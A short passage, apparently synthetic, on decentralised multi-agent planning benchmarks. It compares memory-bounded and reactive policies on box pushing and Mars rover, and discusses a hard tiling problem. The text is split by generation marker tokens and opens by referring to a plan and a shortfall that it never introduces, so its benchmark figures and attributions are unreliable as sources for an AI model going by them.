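The bounded-memory algorithm can represent this plan with two memory states, because its rules may differ from step to step. With two states, it found a joint policy worth only 120.30. The shortfall of 49 therefore comes from the search rather than the memory limit.

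Box pushing has many more states and observations than the tiger problem, yet agents that use only their current observation achieve 92 percent of the best known value. On the Mars rover benchmark, such agents scored 252.63 at horizon 100, more than the window search (234.06) but less than the sequential method (255.18). Sinha and colleagues conclude that the field needs benchmarks that require agents to remember more.

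In the tiling problem from the hardness proof, for example, an agent on the 1,024 × 1,024 board that remembers only its last three observations can't repeat its 20-bit address. The horizon is less than half as long as in the benchmarks, but a solver would have to plan for about a million possible addresses per agent, and merging or forgetting them would change the answer.
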